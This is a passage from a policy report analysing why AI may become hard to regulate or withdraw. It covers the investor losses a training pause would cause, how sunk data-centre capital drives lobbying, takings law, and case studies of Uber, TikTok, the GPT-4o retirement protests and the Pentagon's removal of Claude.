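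If investors took such a rule as a sign that stricter ones were coming, share prices might fall by more than the rule's cost, even though the testing itself would be no more expensive. Legislators would then have a reason to say clearly what they plan to do next.

A halt to training very large models is different because it removes a main reason for building more data centres. Capital Economics' mild forecast assumes that demand for AI services stays firm, which could still be true under such a halt.

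Halting the services themselves would do more damage. Carpinelli and colleagues describe a rack of 72 AI chips that costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. If the rack is fully used, a year's rent exceeds the cost of the hardware. American data centres produce these services domestically, so no fall in imports would offset the loss. Businesses would also lose a tool they rely on, and none of the growth figures Sacks cites measures its value to them.

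### An estimate of what a pause would cost investors

In May 2026, the investment blog Bayesian Investor estimated how a pause in AI development would affect share prices. In the modelled scenario, an international agency restricts the most powerful data centres for two years from the start of 2028. In the central case, the S&P 500 immediately falls by 27.8%, a loss of about $20 trillion. A year later, the index has partly recovered and is down 17.6%.

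| Group of companies | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Chip makers | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Companies outside AI | −12.0% | −0.6% |

The author assumes that the pause cuts spending on training by 90% and slows AI progress to a fifth of its normal speed. He also assumes that, without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to climb to 30% a year by 2040. Much of the loss depends on the second assumption. AI revenue in the model is only 2% lower in 2028 than in 2027, so shareholders mostly lose growth that they had expected but not yet received. The length of the pause makes little difference, as a one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5% and a four-year pause lowers it by 29.6%.

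The author calls some of his assumptions "fairly arbitrary", and varying two of them together gives an immediate fall of anywhere from 18.9% to 35.9%. The model also puts the AI sector's implied loss of market value at about $840 trillion, which is hard to believe because it is more than eleven times the combined value of all the companies in the model. The percentages in the table cannot follow directly from that number. The author has money at stake, as about a third of his wealth was in one chip maker's shares, but he has also donated to groups that are preparing for a pause.

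Readers objected that the estimate confuses the stock market with the economy, and that money leaving AI shares would soon go into other companies. The first objection is right, but the stock market does affect the economy. The economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), uses an estimate that people spend about 2.7 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. Knightley prefers 1.5 cents, because rich households own most of the shares and spend less of any gain. A $20 trillion loss would then reduce annual spending by $300 billion to $540 billion, or roughly 0.9% to 1.6% of US GDP today. The true figure would be lower, since foreigners own some of the shares and the model includes a partial recovery, but the upper end would still cancel most of a year's ordinary growth. A sudden global pause could plausibly cause a recession, mainly because shareholders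 would feel poorer and spend less.

### What share prices did on 14 September 2026

US stocks fell slightly on Monday 14 September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called over the weekend for slower AI development. The S&P 500 closed 0.48% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). That morning Nvidia fell by more than 3%, and an index of chip makers lost almost 6%. But Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Amazon fell by about 1.6%.

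Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, offered Roytburg an explanation. Nvidia earns its money when other companies build data centres. Microsoft and Google pay for the building and keep adding capacity because they expect demand to grow and do not want to fall behind. If progress slowed, they could stop building and collect the income from what they already own. Amazon's cash flow surged in a similar way after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses.

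If Luria is right, some of the companies with the most sunk capital would gain from a rule that slowed new construction, because their existing data centres would take longer to become obsolete. They would have less reason than chip makers to fight it. But the hyperscalers would still owe rent on leases they have already signed, which complicates his account. A rule that restricted what they could do with existing data centres would also hurt them.

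The day's prices are weak evidence about what a real halt would do, because such a small fall is as consistent with a ruinous pause as with a harmless one. Luria himself doubted that any slowdown was happening, since no company had announced a stop to training. If an actual pause would cut the index by 27.8%, as Bayesian Investor estimates, investors raising their odds of a pause by less than two percentage points would be enough to explain the 0.48% fall.

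Other news moved prices too. Brent crude rose by about 1% to $105.68 a barrel, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds reached 5.38%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Fed would raise interest rates that week. These could explain the whole fall in the index, but they are a weaker explanation for why chip makers and hyperscalers moved in opposite directions. Communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, closed up 2.79% while technology fell by 1.67%, so the split lasted beyond the morning.

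### Too big to fail

Governments sometimes rescue a company because its collapse would hurt too many other people. If lenders expect a rescue, they charge the company less interest, and it can take more risks. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the government might guarantee the financing of AI infrastructure. After an outcry, she said she had meant only that government and the private sector should both play their part, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). Sacks ruled out a bailout. Later that month he warned of a recession, which some people took as an argument for a bailout, and he had to repeat that he opposed one. His two positions are hard to reconcile, because a president who believed the warning would struggle to let the industry fail.

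An AI company can benefit from looking too big to fail without ever receiving a bailout. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that this impression reassures investors and lets OpenAI warn politicians in Washington that they will be blamed for a stock market crash if they withdraw their support. The same warning would work against a safety rule, and it is more persuasive when other companies depend on OpenAI's payments. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists OpenAI commitments of $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft in her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* to a Senate committee.

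Leicht still thinks a bailout is unlikely. The government rescued car makers in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many voters in an important state, and it rescued Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. OpenAI has few employees, most of them in California, and a crash would weaken the case that AI was vital. Other companies could also take over its computing capacity, and voters dislike AI companies. Leicht's belief that a bust would mainly hurt large investors now looks weaker, because AI companies and developers have borrowed heavily since then. Myers West, by contrast, says that a bailout is "arguably already underway".

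Government financial support could make safety rules easier to impose if it came with conditions. Brookings notes that Congress began giving railway companies land and cheap loans in 1862 but did little to protect small towns from high fares, and created a regulator only in 1887. Brookings wants any public money for AI to come with a duty to serve all customers fairly. A government could also make safety testing a condition, and it would have the most influence before committing to the support.

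Ramzanali opposes bailouts and wants Congress to prepare for a crash now, because legislators in a crisis tend to pass whatever is ready. If the government did help companies, he would want it to take shares in return. He proposes turning stranded data centres into a public computing service, extending unemployment insurance, and creating a regulator for AI and digital markets. He would also bar companies from owning both data centres and AI models, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. After a crash, owners would have less income to protect from such laws. But Congress would be debating them while trying to revive investment, and the surviving companies could argue that new rules would delay the recovery.

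## Does sunk investment strengthen the companies or the regulator?

An owner with money sunk in a data centre has its own reason to fight a new rule, even where nobody fears a recession. But being unable to move the building weakens its position if the government imposes the rule anyway.

The companies' strength and the regulator's both come from the same sum of money. The $10 billion data centre described earlier would earn $12 billion above its running costs but sell for only $3 billion once open. Before construction, taxes and rules can cost the company at most $2 billion, or it will not build. Afterwards they can cost it up to $9 billion before it would rather sell. Economists who study lobbying treat such a sum as what the owner will fight for, while those who study foreign investment treat it as a hostage that gives the government leverage over the owner.

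### Why threatened owners lobby hardest

Governments protect declining industries such as textiles, steel and shipbuilding much more than growing ones, although growing industries can better afford to lobby. *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) attributes this to differences in who keeps the gains from lobbying.

Suppose investors want a 10% return, so a plant that earns $1 billion a year indefinitely is worth $10 billion, which is also what a new plant costs. If the industry wins a subsidy worth $0.3 billion a year to each plant, existing plants are briefly worth $13 billion. Newcomers then build until competition pushes earnings back to $1 billion, and the companies that paid for the lobbying gain nothing lasting. Now suppose instead that demand has fallen before the subsidy, so each plant earns only $0.6 billion a year and is worth $6 billion. The same subsidy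 raises its value to $9 billion. The owners keep the whole gain because nobody will spend $10 billion to build a plant worth $9 billion.

In the full model, industries switch at random between high and low demand, and offer contributions to a government that weighs them against the public's welfare. While demand is low, a company is worth

V = (b + λF) / (r + λ)

where b is its yearly profit after lobbying costs, λ is the yearly rate at which demand recovers, F is the cost of entering the industry, and r is the interest rate. If λ and r are both 10%, F is $10 billion and b is $0.4 billion, the company is worth $7 billion. Every extra $0.1 billion a year that lobbying brings in adds $0.5 billion to its value. A company facing high demand is already worth F, and newcomers stop it from being worth more, so it has no reason to lobby.

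Taken literally, the model implies that a booming industry like AI would lobby little. But a strict safety rule could reduce the value of existing data centres below the cost of building new ones. If a $10 billion data centre is worth only $7 billion under the rule, its owner could regain up to $3 billion by getting the rule repealed, and no newcomer would compete that gain away. In the model, even growing industries lobby when newcomers cannot enter, and shortages of chips and grid connections keep some newcomers out of AI today. However, if demand for computing keeps growing, its price will eventually rise enough to make new data centres worth building under the rule, and the old ones will recover their value. A growing industry therefore has less to lose from a rule than a declining one.

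The evidence for the model is stronger on declining industries than on sunk costs. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud describe early regressions in which falling demand was associated with more lobbying only when combined with sunk capital, and only in some versions of the analysis. Egerod and Justesen (2022), in *Asset Specificity, Corporate Protection and Trade Policy*, studied requests for tariffs against underpriced imports in 19 jurisdictions and found that governments gave more protection to companies with more fixed assets. Both studies concern trade, where foreign companies, which cannot vote, bear part of the cost of protection. Legislators who weaken a safety rule put their own voters at risk, so they may be less willing to do it.

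A government could offer to compensate the owners instead. Davis (2019), in *Protection as a Commitment Problem*, explains that a threatened industry might refuse compensation for opening trade because open trade shrinks the industry and its political influence, so a later government could stop the payments. An AI company that accepted yearly payments for halting its training runs would have the same worry.

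### Owners on the other side

A rule can also protect assets. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a fight between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. The more an asset is worth, the more political power its owner has. Some of that power comes from lobbying, and the rest comes from politicians' reluctance to damage an important industry even when nobody lobbies them. A policy that reduces the value of oil fields therefore makes the next such policy easier to pass, while a decade of inaction makes it harder.

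Colgan and colleagues expect the hardest fights where owners could lose everything and cannot move into another business. An investment fund can sell its oil shares, but an oil company cannot easily turn its refineries into anything else. Owners whose assets were threatened by climate change were slow to organise. In the 1980s and early 1990s, most owners of coastal property did not know they had anything at stake, while the fossil fuel companies were already well organised. By 2017, institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets were asking the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris climate agreement.

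In AI, the owners with something to protect might include banks and hospitals that fear AI-assisted hacking, insurers that would pay for the damage, and publishers whose work AI companies copy. Many of them also use AI or hold shares in AI companies, so they may not want strict rules. The theory is a rough guide at best. Norway, for example, is rich in oil but fairly favourable to climate policy, which Colgan and colleagues attribute partly to its culture and institutions.

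Companies that expect to profit from a policy may even push it too far. In *Special Interest Climate Policy*, Gerlagh and Liski (2023) model a contest between fossil and renewable energy companies in which the renewable side eventually buys a faster transition than would be best for society. In *Existential Politics*, Green wants governments to use tax, finance and trade institutions to create more owners who profit from climate policy. An AI safety rule that required outside testing would create companies that make money from testing and would lobby to keep the rule.

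### Why a moderate rule may not last

Investors can see these fights coming before they build. Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020), in *All or nothing*, model what happens when they do:

1. The government announces a carbon tax.
2. Energy companies decide what to build, and cannot undo it afterwards.
3. The government now prefers a different tax, because it wants more revenue or because a lobby has persuaded it.
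4. Investors foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and plan for the tax that they expect the government to want later.

Given this foresight, the tax is either zero or so high that nobody invests in fossil energy. No assets are stranded in either case, but the possibility of stranding rules out a moderate tax.

The outcome depends on the lobbying power of people who own land and fossil resources. The lobbying power of energy companies and the government's need for revenue make no difference. MCC's *Landowners play a decisive role in the success of climate policy* (2019) explains that wind turbines, solar plants and energy crops need a lot of land, so landowners gain from strict climate policy. This fits Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's point about newcomers, because rivals can add power plants but not land.

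A limit on the size of AI training runs could be unstable in a similar way. If companies expect a future government to relax the limit, they will build data centres for larger runs, then lobby for the change so that they can use them as planned. If they expect the limit to last, they will not build these data centres, and fewer owners will have a reason to oppose it. A duty to test models, by contrast, costs too little to make a data centre unprofitable, so companies have little reason to invest in the expectation that it will be repealed.

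MCC's researchers add that a tax on carbon-intensive investments would be less exposed to policy reversals than a tax on emissions. The AI equivalent would be a condition that a company has to meet before construction.

### The race to learn

Unlike the government in the energy model, a government that regulates AI still has to find out what it wants, so it faces Collingridge's dilemma. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) recasts the dilemma as a race between policymakers who are learning about the technology and an industry that is gaining political power. Policymakers learn mostly by watching people use the technology, so holding the industry back would also slow their learning.

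Callander says an industry gets this power from money, public sympathy, and having many voters in politically important places who work for it or its suppliers. AI companies have a great deal of money and have begun to spend it on election campaigns. They have few employees, but data-centre construction gives them allies in many districts. As a warning, Callander cites the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

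The first companies to enter can also use their influence against competitors by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later companies then copy that approach because it is the safer choice, so nobody finds out whether another would have worked better. Callander suggests giving a dedicated agency authority over AI before the industry grows too strong. He also suggests keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public goodwill.

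The chapter does not test its argument, which is about growth in general rather than sunk capital. An AI company that rented all its computers by the hour would gain political power as it grew, even though it had little to lose if it stopped.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, argued almost the opposite in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company choosing between countries can demand good terms. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot leave, and local people gradually learn to run the business. The government then raises taxes or takes over the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal goes out of date.

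Economists call it a hold-up problem when one side makes an investment that is worth much less elsewhere and the other side then demands a better deal. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* applies the idea to data centres and chip factories. Once a company has built one, the host government could raise the agreed tax rate, renegotiate access to land or electricity, require the company to keep data in the country, or in extreme cases seize the asset.

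The wave of nationalisations in the 1970s seemed to prove Vernon right, but some companies still protected themselves. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe two American copper companies whose mines Chile nationalised in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

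The theory has predicted outcomes much less well outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power affected the terms the companies got, but that it had no built-in tendency to shift to the host country. Eden and colleagues describe a study of foreign car makers in Mexico in which the government was strongest when the companies first wanted to enter. The companies grew stronger after they built ties with local suppliers and dealers. In India between 1973 and 1985, foreign companies with larger investments and more advanced technology were better at defending their terms over time.

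AI looks more like those cases than like copper. A data centre is as immovable as a mine, but the host government usually also wants the next generation of chips and models, which the company can withhold. Oil companies responded similarly to Canada's National Energy Program by moving rigs out of the country, cancelling investments and getting help from the US government.

Vernon's theory also assumes that the owner is foreign. Few Chilean voters can have lost money when Anaconda lost its mines, but many American voters hold shares in hyperscalers through their pension funds. The lobbying models are probably the better guide for an American company's data centre in Virginia. Vernon's theory is more relevant to the same company's data centre in a country where few people own its shares.

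### What investors demand before they build

A company that expects a hold-up can try to prevent it before investing. According to Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, this is why mining contracts have "stability agreements" that make them very hard to revise, and why treaties let foreign investors bring claims against their host countries. Expecting a hold-up also gives the company a reason to influence the host's politics by any means it has. The government's power over sunk capital is therefore one reason companies lobby, and that lobbying weakens the government.

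Marceau and Smart (2002), in *Corporate Lobbying and Commitment Failure in Capital Taxation*, model both effects together. Industries with more sunk capital lobby harder and generally win more tax breaks, but in the long run they still invest less than industries that can move, because lobbying reduces their fear of a hold-up without removing it.

Promises to investors can benefit the host country. In 1985 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the state could not change oil royalties retroactively, while Britain remained free to do so. Fioretti, Iaria and colleagues (2026) compare the two countries and find that the ruling led companies in Norway to adopt an important extraction technology sooner. This evidence concerns royalties, and a government would give up much more by making the same promise about safety. The World Bank argues that companies fear sudden changes more than regulation itself,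 since they routinely invest in heavily regulated places. If so, a government could reassure investors by adopting a clear safety rule early, without promising never to change it.

Host countries find it hard to refuse such promises because they compete for investors, and each country that offers protection attracts more of them. But Guzmán argues in *Bilateral Investment Treaties* that developing countries as a group would probably do better if they all settled the final terms only after investors had committed their money. American states and cities that compete for data centres with tax breaks are in much the same position.

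AI companies in the United States can also ask for pre-emption, a national law that overrides state rules. Such a law would protect a data centre from its host state's rules but not from Congress, which could repeal it.

### What the law lets a government impose

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property. Courts rarely require payment when a rule only makes property less valuable. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in an area where Hadacheck already ran a brickyard. He said the ban cut the value of his land from about $800,000 to $60,000, but he received no compensation.

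Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts have looked mainly at how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. In that case, the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The owner lost, partly because it could keep using the station as before. A company that had to test its models or stop the largest training runs could usually keep running its data centre, so it would probably lose as well.

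The main exception is a rule that leaves land with no economic value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state generally has to compensate the owner for such a rule. The Court also said that owners of movable property used in business should be aware that a new regulation might make it worthless. Chips therefore have less protection from regulation than the land under a data centre, although a government that physically seized them would have to pay for them.

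Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are usually trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the government secret data about its pesticides. It could claim compensation if the government disclosed data submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not data submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure. An AI company would similarly struggle to claim that a disclosure duty had upset its expectations if the duty was in force before it trained the model.

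US law on retroactivity is a weak barrier to new duties on old systems. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court said that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations based on earlier law. Courts sometimes object when Congress attaches large new costs to conduct that ended long ago. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court struck down a requirement that a company pay for retired miners' health care decades after it had left the coal business. By contrast, an order to test a model that a company still sells concerns the company's current conduct.

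Governments are more likely to be liable when they have made a specific promise. In the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law but that the government was liable for breaking its contracts. A state that promises a data centre fixed terms for 20 years could face a similar claim if it later changed them.

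Foreign investors may also be able to bring claims under treaties. Germany decided in 2010 to let its nuclear plants run longer, but ordered an earlier exit after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company, brought a claim of about €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty. Germany's Constitutional Court largely upheld the exit in 2016, but held that the companies were owed some form of compensation for electricity that earlier law had entitled them to produce, and for some of the money they had spent because of the 2010 extension. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion for Vattenfall, which dropped its treaty claim before the tribunal had decided it. The plants still closed, but the dispute made the exit more expensive, partly because the government had granted the extension in 2010.

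An investor with no such promise has a weaker case. Philip Morris used a treaty to challenge Uruguay's strict rules on cigarette packets, and lost in 2016. But even a claim that would fail can deter a small country from regulating, because defending against it costs millions of dollars. An American company cannot bring a treaty claim against the United States, but it may be able to bring one against another country that hosts its data centres.

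### Data centres, chips and model weights

A regulator is strongest when the asset cannot be moved, no other government offers better terms, the owners disagree, and few voters share the loss. Being unable to move the asset also gives the owner more reason to fight, so immobility helps the regulator only if the owner lacks the allies or money to fight well.

Data centres cannot move, so a state has strong leverage over one after it opens. It can use that leverage most easily on local matters such as taxes, water and electricity. If the state tried to regulate training, the company could train its model in another state and use the data centre to serve customers. A hyperscaler can also threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere, which a developer with only one site cannot do. A county that depends on the property tax will care whether the data centre closes, even if voters in the wider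 state may care little about the hyperscaler's profits.

Companies have fewer alternatives to the United States than to any one state, and a company that left the country would still need advanced chips, whose export the United States can restrict. But Congress answers to shareholders across the country and receives much of the industry's lobbying. A rule severe enough to cause defaults would also unite shareholders and lenders against it, whereas milder rules divide them.

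Companies can move chips out of a state by lorry, so a state government has little hold over them. A national government can stop chips at the border if it enforces export controls well. It has even more power before the sale, because a few companies design and make nearly all advanced chips. A limit on new chips would divide chip makers from companies that already owned chips, much as Luria expected a slowdown in construction to do. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's reasoning suggests that existing owners might even lobby for the limit, because it would keep newcomers out. A limit on how companies use existing chips would put owners and makers on the same side. The owners' stake in any one set of chips shrinks quickly as the chips age, but they have usually bought the next set by then.

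**Model weights** are the most mobile of the three. The money spent on training is entirely sunk, but a company can copy the finished file to another country within hours, so that spending gives the country where it trained the model almost no leverage. A government's power over the company comes mainly from the customers in its market. A government with a large market can set conditions for selling there, while one with a small market risks losing access to the model. The company has little reason to fight for a model it is about to replace. It will fight much harder for permission to train and sell the next one, on which it may not have spent much yet.

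A developer that releases open weights, which anyone can download, earns little or nothing from the copies that others run. It has less to lose from a rule on those copies, but the government also gains little by pressuring it, because the developer cannot take the copies back.

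## How does wide use make an AI system harder to restrict?

Model weights give a government little hold over the company that trained them, and the company soon replaces them anyway. The people who use a model may protect it better than the money spent on training does. They can do so in three ways:

- **Users object.** People who like a product complain when they lose it, and politicians who expect complaints may leave it alone.
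- **Organisations build the system into their work.** A company that has written software around one model and trained its staff to use it must redo that work if the model goes.
- **Public services come to need it.** If a hospital or power grid could not run without the system, a regulator who ordered an immediate halt would endanger people.

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, millions of people may love a chatbot that no hospital needs, and a program that balances a power grid could be essential even if few people have heard of it.

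### Growing until a ban is unpopular

Some companies plan to win over users before governments decide what to do about them. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title term for a business whose plan relies heavily on getting the law changed. The company starts operating where it is unclear whether existing rules apply. It grows quickly with investors' money until it is "too big to ban", then asks its users to put pressure on politicians. This works best for well-funded companies with mass appeal, especially against state and local laws.

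A well-known example is Uber, which let people order rides from private drivers in cities where taxis needed special licences. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed customers long waits or no cars at all, and the city dropped the plan. But in 2018, although Uber had become much bigger, the city council froze new ride-hailing licences for a year. By then traffic was worse, and several drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves. Cars that already had licences were allowed to stay on the road.

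Uber and its rival Lyft spent more than $8 million on a 2016 referendum in Austin, Texas, to avoid fingerprint checks on drivers. They lost and left the city. A year later they persuaded the Texas legislature to override Austin's rules, and they came back.

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, by Collier, Dubal and Carter, describes how Uber first disregarded the existing rules, then obtained separate ones that largely suited it. In this account, riders and drivers had little power of their own and depended on Uber or the taxi industry to take up their cause. If so, having many users helps a company that already has lobbyists, but may not achieve much without them.

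*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) is more sympathetic to such companies and identifies opportunities for democratic feedback in what they do. People can judge a taxi service better after trying it, but they learn less from trying an AI model if its worst risks are rare or fall on someone else.

### TikTok

TikTok had far more American users than Uber, and Congress acted against it anyway. An April 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business by 19 January 2025. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or influence what they watched.

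TikTok had asked its users to phone Congress while a House committee was considering the bill. The calls flooded members' offices, and the committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. Some members saw the campaign as proof of the influence they were worried about. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

TikTok went offline for 14 hours, according to ABC30's *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026), and returned after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay the law. On his first day in office he paused enforcement for 75 days, and he later extended the pause four times. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way, but Trump's delays lasted a year. The Center for American Progress overlooks this provision when it objects that the law has no mechanism for presidential delay.

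The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, together own 45% of the new company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept just under 20%, the most the law allows. ABC30 reports that some experts doubt whether the deal fully complies, because the law also forbids any operational relationship with ByteDance.

TikTok's users did not stop Congress from passing the law or the Supreme Court from upholding it, but they may have influenced the president who had to enforce it. iHeart's *TikTok Finalizes Deal To Continue US Operations* (2026) quotes a press release in which TikTok claimed more than 200 million American users and 7.5 million businesses when the deal closed. Trump had other reasons to delay enforcement, so it is hard to tell how much the users mattered. He believed TikTok had helped him win young voters,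 he was negotiating with China over trade, and a major Republican donor's firm owned a large stake in ByteDance.

The law did at least change who owned TikTok without taking the app away, because it offered a sale as an alternative to a ban. An AI safety rule would likewise be easier to enforce if it let a company fix its model and keep serving customers.

### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

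AI users have already resisted losing a model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers. VentureBeat reports that some users had relied on its speed for work, while others had treated it as a confidant or romantic partner.

Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the protest over GPT-4o. More than a fifth of the users called the model a companion, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) had a companion called Rui in ChatGPT and felt that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A user who feels that way would find a rival chatbot a poor substitute, even if it scored higher on every test.

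OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, announcing that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models let people adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. More than 20,000 people reportedly signed a petition. In its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but OpenAI went ahead on schedule.

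The 0.1% figure understates the opposition. OpenAI said in late 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people. Non-paying customers could not choose GPT-4o, so the share was probably higher among those who could. Even so, the protest kept the model available for only about six more months.

Some of the protesters had concerns beyond their own subscriptions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme and put almost 10% under user rights and AI governance, and another 11% under collective action. A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) warned that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, and considered this a safety concern in itself. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) also links emotional attachment to whether people accept regulation.

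The episode is only indirect evidence about safety rules because no government was involved. Unhappy customers could cancel, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to give in that a regulator would not have. OpenAI could also prepare a replacement before trying again, whereas a regulator would have to rely on the company to do that.

### What it took to remove Claude from the US government

A dispute in 2026 better shows how hard it is for an organisation to switch AI systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except for the Pentagon and similar agencies, which were given six months (Fortune, 2026).

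A Pentagon memo dated 6 March gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's AI technology, a period that ended on 2 September. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had to stop using Claude on Pentagon work. Commanders could ask for an exemption only for critical operations with no viable alternative.

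Claude was then the only model from an AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised how much they depended on Claude (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

A source close to the software company Palantir told Scientific American, for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that changing the model itself was easy. The rest of the switch was slow because technicians had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, any replacement needed security approval, and staff had to learn a new model's mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new model's.

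Air Force Times (2026) found staff and contractors who disliked the order. Some delayed complying because they expected a settlement, and some went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and targeting, because developers had created many of its workflows with Claude. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

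Civilian agencies generally had an easier time switching. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that Treasury engineers switched without trouble, while NASA had two Claude chatbots with no obvious replacement. The State Department moved its chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. OpenAI had retired that model from ChatGPT less than three weeks earlier, so it may not have been as good as the one it replaced.

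| Where agencies used Claude | What removal involved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Coding by about 100 Treasury engineers | Moving to tools from OpenAI and Google | Days |
| The State Department's chatbot | Changing the model | Days |
| Two NASA chatbots | Finding a replacement | Six months allowed |
| Maven | Changing the model and rebuilding workflows | Finished months before September |
| All classified Pentagon systems | Disconnecting Claude and approving replacements | About 90% done after six months |

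The Pentagon replaced Claude much sooner than the contractor's estimate suggested. According to Breaking Defense, it had OpenAI's models running within weeks, and Michael already considered the leading models largely interchangeable. In September he told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir attracts customers by letting them switch between models.

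Some of the delay may have come from people waiting to see who would win in court. In March, a California judge halted Trump's order and one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. She ruled for the company again in August, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic was again offering Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

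A large, security-conscious organisation with good alternatives and strong orders from above probably needs roughly seven months to replace one model. Other organisations could need longer. Kahn describes the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent that carries out tasks by itself, and an organisation that had handed whole jobs to agents would have more to rebuild. A regulator also has less control over thousands of private companies than a defence secretary has over his own staff.

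Michael concluded that the military should "never again" rely on one AI supplier, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Using several suppliers makes it easier to drop any one of them, but it does not make the military less dependent on AI. A rule that restricted all the leading models at once would still leave the military without a replacement.

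### How deep dependence goes

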